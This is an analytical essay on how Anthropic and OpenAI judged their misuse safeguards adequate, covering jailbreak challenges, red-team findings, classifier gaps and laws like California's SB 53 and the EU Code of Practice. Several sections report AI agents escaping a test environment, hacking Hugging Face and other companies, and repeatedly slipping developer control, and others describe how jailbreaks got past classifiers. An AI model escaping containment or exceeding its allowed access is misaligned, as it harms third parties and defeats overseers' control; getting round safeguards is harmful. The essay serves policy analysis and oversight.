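Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had not established that the model needed the safeguards but could no longer rule it out. Under its policy, Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is below it.

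The company then had to show that it was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of its argument, interprets this requirement in a "largely qualitative" way. Anthropic would identify the most likely ways for AI to help individuals make and use weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in their path. It argued that nobody could put a reliable number on the risk. It also said that universal jailbreaks were widely available and easy to use when it wrote the standard, and that the aim had been to end that situation.

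Anthropic acknowledged that a stricter reader might expect it to block every path to harm, or to block the likely ones with complete certainty. It reasonably rejected both readings, because the policy's criteria on monitoring and repair are based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. The red-teaming criterion suggests a reading in between, since it requires evidence that attackers are highly unlikely to get help consistently. A safeguard can be a significant obstacle and still fall short of that standard if determined attackers can consistently get past it.

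In one respect, the report is stricter than the policy's wording, because Anthropic measured harm against the tools attackers had in 2023 rather than the "other available tools" that existed by 2025.

It offered public evidence on each of the seven criteria, though much more on some than on others:

| Criterion | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Advice from Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop | Anthropic kept the details internal |
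| Several layers of defence | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and later checks for jailbreaks | The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons |
| Red-teaming | Public challenge, bug bounty, automated tests and work with outside partners | The largest tests used earlier classifiers |
| Rapid repair | Retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% | Some attacks could require weeks or months of new work |
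| Monitoring | A list of warning signs, with action by the Responsible Scaling Officer within 30 days | The signs had almost no numerical limits |
| Trusted users | Manual vetting, security requirements and continued monitoring | No measurement of whether this was equivalent to the classifiers |
| Partners' systems | Consistent classifiers and uniform access controls | Anthropic kept the documentation confidential |

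In the best-known red-teaming result, from the public challenge of February 2025, four people got answers to all eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* adds that the participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model and that four teams shared $55,000. According to Anthropic, the successful participants each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and 50 on average. These times give some meaning to version 3's comparison with the "initial" classifiers, because success after 20 hours would suggest a weaker system, but four people are a very small sample.

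The test was easier than a real attack in one respect. Participants received feedback from an automated grader and needed at least 40 rounds of it to answer the sixth question. An attacker with little training would not have a grader to check which answers were right.

However, the challenge tested a classifier for chemical weapons, while the classifiers protecting Opus 4 covered biological weapons. Anthropic also used smaller classifiers for the launch and aimed to block fewer harmless requests. It warned that the deployed system might be less robust than the results implied.

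It tried to fill that gap with automated tests. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked in an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had survived thousands of hours of testing. This is good evidence that the new system handled old attacks better, but weaker evidence of how it would handle attackers who study it.

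Before launch, Anthropic also ran a bounty that tested the ASL-3 classifiers on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. The bounty and other red-teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes available for all of them. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic describes the bounty that replaced this one on the day of the launch and invites reports of universal jailbreaks posted in public.

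### How useful a successful jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that jailbreaks often damage the model's answers, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may still learn little. In the public challenge, graders gave marks for specific details that an unprotected model often included. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers scored 4.8 and unprotected answers 7.0, so the attackers got about 70% as much detail. On the second question, jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than unprotected ones. Anthropic noted that participants moved on once they reached the pass mark, so the scores probably understate what participants could have obtained.

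A small trial gave stronger support. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model and a working jailbreak supplied by an expert. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

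With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from using the jailbroken model. It could detect a large benefit, since it found one for the unprotected model. But it tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would degrade the model's answers as much.

The 2023 wording might have led to a different decision on the same evidence. Four participants in the February challenge obtained answers to every question. If the challenge had been the official test of an ASL-3 model under that wording, Anthropic would have had to argue that the answers were not useful enough to matter. Under the 2025 interpretation, the same result could support the launch because the participants took so long to succeed.

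### The failures Anthropic expected

Anthropic assumed that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so it worried most about a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It expected such a jailbreak to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

At the upper end of that range, the model would be open to such attacks for 36 to 73 days a year. Case (b), a single three-day gap, would be well within what Anthropic expected when it approved the safeguards. The estimate was also not a limit. Anthropic thought it very likely that it would notice and consider costly remedies if jailbreaks were available far more often, but it described its list of possible responses as examples "rather than commitments".

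The expectation is reassuring only if the assumption about long projects is correct. Anthropic acknowledged that a beginner might get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out over the following months without the model. In that case, three days of access could be enough. Anthropic thought this less likely than repeated use, but said it could not be confident.

It based its forecast of quick repairs partly on an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Researchers sorted the prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the older half, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier let through 0.53% of attacks in the newer half, down from 11%, but false alarms on one set of harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another one to two hours, although deploying a new classifier could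 take days.

Anthropic's later paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the first system came close to preventing universal jailbreaks. But the company's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, although Anthropic had said it could often make repairs in one to ten days.

Version 2.2 was in force until February 2026, so the gap must have overlapped with it by about five months or more. The gap probably breached that version's repair criterion if an attacker could have got a lot of help through it, even if Anthropic acted quickly once it knew.

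### OpenAI's first High-biology launches

OpenAI first applied its safeguards for High biological capability on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic, it called this a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company then treated gpt-5-thinking the same way.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed advice on risky biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and sends them to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user can see the answer. Staff can also ban users or, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

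Several groups tried to break this system before launch:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. They also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.
- Sixteen experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that the content was permissible.
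- FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities. It warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure, but thought the system more resilient than others it had tested in a comparable way.

UK AISI's results resemble case (a), except that its testers had advantages over ordinary attackers. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policies and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that the testers could test others separately. Under a criterion about attackers with "realistic access levels", like Anthropic's, such a result would not be a straightforward failure. But once an expert has found an attack, someone without special access may be able to copy it.

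When OpenAI published the card, it still planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. At least for these attacks, the launch therefore relied on OpenAI's own view that the patches worked. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarizes an update from that September, UK AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

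The card also gives something close to a pass mark for the fast classifier, which OpenAI set to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. It caught 96% in testing. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test, but OpenAI gave no required figure for it. The reasoning model checks only what the fast classifier flags, so together they would catch about 80% of dangerous answers (0.96 × 0.838) if both rates applied to the same answers.

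The model itself gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the hardest prompts. If the monitors missed 20% of those answers, users would receive unsafe answers to about 2.4% of the prompts. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because OpenAI used different test sets for each layer and the failures may overlap.

A further experiment tested whether ChatGPT agent would help people without a biology background. Participants took one-hour quizzes about two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and reasonably concluded that there was no large effect. However, its threat model assumed weeks or months of persistent use, and a one-hour quiz cannot measure how much a user would learn in that time.

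### How the Safety Advisory Group reached its finding

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High, and then used an internal Safeguards Report to decide whether the protections were good enough. The OpenAI card is a public summary of that report. It organises the case around three claims:

1. Users cannot cause severe harm through the expected routes, because of the refusals and monitors.
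2. If dangerous help does get through, OpenAI will detect the user and respond before severe harm occurs.
3. Security controls make it harder for someone to steal a version of the model without refusals.

To test the second claim, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The system flagged every active red-teamer, and staff banned their accounts. This is a useful result, but professional red-teamers send many suspicious requests in a short time, and a patient attacker might stand out less.

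The group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, although OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. OpenAI accepted this mainly because finding a jailbreak would be difficult, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to notice and fix publicly known jailbreaks. It also admitted that users might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the model's reasoning, even if the system blocked the final answer.

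The card does not estimate how long a jailbreak would remain available, whereas Anthropic forecast one day in five to ten. It also does not specify how many universal attacks the testers would have had to find for the group to reject the launch. The seven known attacks did not prevent a favourable finding once OpenAI had patched them.

The commentary *ChatGPT Agent*, published the following week, criticised the security part of the case instead. It objected that OpenAI had not clearly stated whether it met its High security standard, and that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" anyway. Outsiders can check claims about deployment safeguards more easily, because they can attack the product themselves.

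### What developers reported in 2026

The strongest outside test results of 2026 concern cyberattacks. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The testers developed some of them within hours, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its full ability. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected more red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

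This is the closest public example of case (a), though it concerns cyberattacks rather than biology. Anthropic's 2023 wording would very likely have blocked such a launch if the help was serious enough, because it required experts to fail to elicit that help, and here they kept succeeding in each round. OpenAI's wording allowed the company to rely on its fixes and other layers of safeguards, and it released the model.

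Anthropic had a better result for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government bodies, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal cyber jailbreak. If testers spent 3,000 hours in total and had the same chance of success in each hour, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Attackers around the world could together spend 1,000 hours in a day.

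*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN got 11 previously known jailbreaks to work on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The drop is encouraging, but a count of jailbreaks does not show how dangerous each one is, and 0DIN had not finished testing Fable 5 when the model went offline.

The companies reported plenty of measurements for these launches, but hardly any results that the safeguards had to reach:

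| Model | Pass mark | Measured result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | None, only a forecast of how often jailbreaks would be available | Share of attacks blocked, hours needed for a jailbreak | The safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 95% for one of the two monitors | Share of dangerous content caught, number of attacks found | The safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
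| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | No universal cyber jailbreak in thousands of hours | The risks are comparable to those of models already on sale |
| OpenAI's Astra, September 2026 | None | Refusal of 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests | The safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports follow a similar pattern for biology. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic went through the same six kinds of safeguard as in May 2025, from classifiers to rapid response, and then assessed the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify any result that a public report must show. Outsiders can only infer from a model's release that an internal council approved the safety case.

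### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after somebody got past its safeguards, but it did so because of a US government order, not its own policy. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

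Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government lifted its export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards first. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

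The public could have used the bypass for at most three days, as in case (b), but the model was unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic's own policy would not have required the model to be unavailable. None of the four thresholds in the policy's table concerns cyberattacks, so the table contained no standard for the safeguards in dispute.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that nearly all new releases would stop if the government held every company to the same standard. The results for GPT-5.6 make that prediction plausible.

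Its other main argument was that many weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the incident itself did little harm. But the argument's baseline changes as developers release new models, whereas the Opus 4 report's baseline was the tools available in 2023.

In June, Anthropic proposed an industry-wide scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools (a moving baseline), how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. The proposal would help companies decide which failures to fix first, but it did not specify a score at which a company should take a model offline.

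Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks. It had dropped the same 30-day minimum from its policy in 2024, so the measure evidently remained useful after it stopped being a commitment.

No developer appears to have announced that it delayed or withdrew a model because deployment safeguards failed its own adequacy test. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, but for reasons of security during development. It also patched UK AISI's seven attacks before launching ChatGPT agent, but did not report that this delayed the release.

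The lack of such cases does not prove that the tests have no effect, because companies may fix problems before anyone has to make a formal decision. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, and it doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. But outsiders cannot tell whether companies always pass because they fix problems in time or because the test is impossible to fail. They could tell if companies published the pass mark and the results of the rounds that missed it.

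## What the wording binds a company to in law

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can sue those that do not. The Attorney General can also demand unpublished test records. But California lets each company define adequate safeguards, so the company's wording determines what the state would have to prove in court.

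### California's duty to follow a published framework

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors.

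Another of the ten things a company must describe is how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The act does not specify how good the mitigations must be, so a company could satisfy this clause by describing an outcome test or by writing that its chief executive will decide.

A company may also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the act sets no standard for the justification. If a framework requires red-teamers to fail and they succeed, the company could, on a literal reading, drop the requirement the next day, release the model the day after, and publish the new version and its justification up to 30 days after the change. The Attorney General could reply that the company remains bound by the version on its website until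 it posts a new one, but the act doesn't settle whether that is correct.

SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it.

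Penalties under the act depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. The act does not define what counts as one violation. A company that kept a model on sale for 60 days after the model failed its test would face a maximum penalty of $1 million if the release counts as one violation, or $60 million if each day counts separately.

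The act is stricter than some frameworks in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot exclude a risk on the grounds that a rival's poorly protected chatbot provides similar information. The phrase "other available tools" in Anthropic's 2024 policy might have allowed that argument.

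### What the state would have to prove

If a framework contains an outcome test, such as the invented clause about ten biologists, the state can prove a breach with the test records and the release date. Some standards depend on a judgment instead, as OpenAI's depends on a finding by its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). To prove a breach of such a standard, the state would probably have to show that nobody made the finding, that the people who made it did not believe it, or that the company skipped a required step, such as the Safeguards Report.

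Skipped steps are the easiest of these to prove, so a detailed procedure gives the state something to enforce even if it sets no standard the safeguards must meet. Bad faith is much harder to prove, because the best evidence would be an internal message admitting that the safeguards were not good enough, and outsiders rarely see such messages. SB 53 helps a little by barring developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and by making companies keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years.

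The state might also argue that no reasonable committee could have reached the finding. California courts have addressed a similar question in contract law. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a buyer had agreed to purchase land for a shopping centre if his broker obtained leases that satisfied him. The California Supreme Court explained that when satisfaction concerns something like a machine's mechanical fitness, courts ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. When it depends on personal judgment, they ask only whether the person was honest. The court applied the honesty test because judging a lease involved too many factors for the reasonable-person test.

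A safety framework is not a contract, so a court might not follow this approach. If it did, it might treat a finding that a classifier works like the judgment about the machine, and a finding about the total risk of catastrophe more like the judgment about the leases. By that reasoning, the broader the judgment a framework calls for, the less closely a court would examine it.

This gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. A developer that measures a jailbreak rate of 1.2% has a legal problem if it promised a rate below 1%, but probably not if it promised to keep risk acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to judgment standards before SB 53 took effect, so the act did not cause the move, but it does make going back legally riskier.

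### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under the act came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High cyberattack capability. OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse, though it wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to automate the model at scale and reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals.

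The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lists four requirements for a model with High cyber capability: security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and work to help defenders. Midas argued that OpenAI did not appear to have met the misalignment requirement, and that SB 53 made the framework legally binding.

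OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the system card. The company also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

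OpenAI's reading is sensible in that a model that loses track of a task after an hour is less able to carry out a long plan against its developer, however good it is at hacking. But a company can rely on such a condition only if it is in the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were not ambiguous and that OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. Midas also questioned the factual claim, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

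OpenAI and Midas disagreed about whether the requirement applied. OpenAI did not argue that it had met the requirement, though it might have met it quite easily. The framework accepts "one or more" of five claims as protection against a misaligned model, and one is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. OpenAI could have put the same proxy evaluations into a Safeguards Report, and the SAG could have found that the risk was sufficiently minimized. The decision would have been the same, but Midas would have had very little basis for its complaint. Midas could make a specific accusation only because the framework ties the safeguards to a definite trigger.

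A court would have to consider three separate duties:

| Duty under SB 53 | What would decide the case |
|---|---|
| Comply with the framework | What the framework means. An honest misreading would be no defence |
| Make no misleading statement about compliance | Whether OpenAI's statement was in good faith and reasonable, even if it was wrong |
| Publish and justify material changes | Whether the system card explained the existing requirement or narrowed it |

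If the system card narrowed the requirement, OpenAI had until about 7 March to publish a modified framework with a justification. It does not appear to have published one.

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced a finding on GPT-5.3-Codex since.

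The accusation came up again in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that the models had clearly worked on their own for days. Those models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also classed as High. OpenAI's February defence would be much weaker for a model that behaved this way.

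Johnston also thought the models reached the Critical level on a plain reading, and at that level the framework calls for a halt in development. But he conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

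### California's lawsuit over the July incident

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and the state sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that the company missed signs of the agents' escape and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its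 agents more than 80 times during testing.

The title page cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, meaning conditions that endanger or obstruct the public. It does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

Neither approach requires the state to prove that OpenAI failed its own adequacy test. To show that a promise of constant oversight was misleading, the state can compare it with what the monitors did that weekend. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, and the state could bring it even if OpenAI had never published a framework. Vague wording may therefore protect a company from a claim that it broke its framework, but not from every claim about the same conduct.

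OpenAI disputes the suit. A spokesperson complained that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

### Anthropic's separate legal document

Anthropic has reduced the chance of a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex by keeping its legal commitments separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3 of the RSP says that separate compliance documents address the company's duties under SB 53. Anthropic announced the main one, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. The framework sorts capabilities into tiers and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

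In the announcement, the company refers to its approach to mitigations but does not specify what result they must achieve to be adequate. It praises SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which the table in the RSP omits and which were the subject in dispute when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5.

If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the RSP's promise to keep classifiers at least as robust as those of 2025 is legally binding only to the extent that the compliance framework repeats it. The Attorney General could argue that the RSP also meets the act's definition of a framework, since it is a documented set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. No court appears to have decided this.

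Separating voluntary policy from legal obligations can benefit the public, because a company may promise more if missing a target does not expose it to a penalty. However, most outsiders read and criticise the RSP, and may assume that the law enforces its commitments.

The act still partly covers the RSP and the Risk Reports, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic reported that its classifiers covered every product when it knew they did not, the state could sue regardless of what the compliance framework contained. A false statement based on a mistaken belief, such as the one behind the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, would be exempt if the belief was honest and reasonable.

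OpenAI moved partway towards the same arrangement in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which makes it harder to argue that the older document has no legal force.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act nearly imposed its own adequacy test. The version the governor signed in December 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court rather than the company would have decided what was unreasonable.

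That version never took effect. The governor had negotiated an amendment with legislators and signed it on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The amendment, which the New York State Senate publishes, repealed the original article and replaced it. The new article follows SB 53 closely, and some of its legislative findings repeat California's almost word for word. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols but drops the prohibition on unreasonable risk.

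Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the European Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", whatever they promise in their own frameworks. One way to comply is to follow the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other means.

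Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It has to do several things to reach that decision:

1. For each risk, define measurable tiers, normally based on what a model can do, and explain how it will use them to decide what is acceptable.
2. Put in place mitigations that are appropriate and robust enough against pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning.
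3. Leave a safety margin for the limits of its evidence and for safeguards that might fail.
4. If the risk is still not acceptable, add mitigations or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.

This restores part of a test, because a signatory has to set its criteria before it applies them and cannot proceed after an unfavourable finding. But the requirement to be measurable applies mainly to the capability threshold. The code specifies no jailbreak rate or number of red-teaming hours, and "acceptable" and "appropriate" leave about as much room for judgment as "sufficiently minimize". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on this chapter, still has placeholder sections for each developer to fill in.

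The larger change is that the Commission can, in effect, find safeguards inadequate even if the developer followed its own framework fully. A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a very similar clause. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, demand further mitigations, or restrict or recall the model.

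Each signatory chooses which attackers its security must stop, much as RAND defines its security levels, but the list has to include insiders. Engineers with standing access to the weights are plainly insiders, though Anthropic excluded them from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. How strong the protection against them must be depends on the developer's own goal and a list of expected measures, so a successful theft would not automatically breach the code.

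By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Legal standard for safeguards | None beyond the company's framework | None beyond the company's protocols | They must mitigate systemic risk |
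| Who can enforce it | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the European maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for one violation.

### European enforcement since August 2026

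The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their escaped agents hacked other companies. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies.

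The legal doubt arises because the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers the incidents, the Commission may have no power to punish the companies for inadequate containment during tests, which is when the agents escaped. The code supports the opposite reading, since signatories accept duties throughout a model's development. The argument may also differ between the two models that attacked Hugging Face, because one was unreleased and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale when OpenAI disclosed the attack.

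The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reported that day in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open proceedings before the end of the month.
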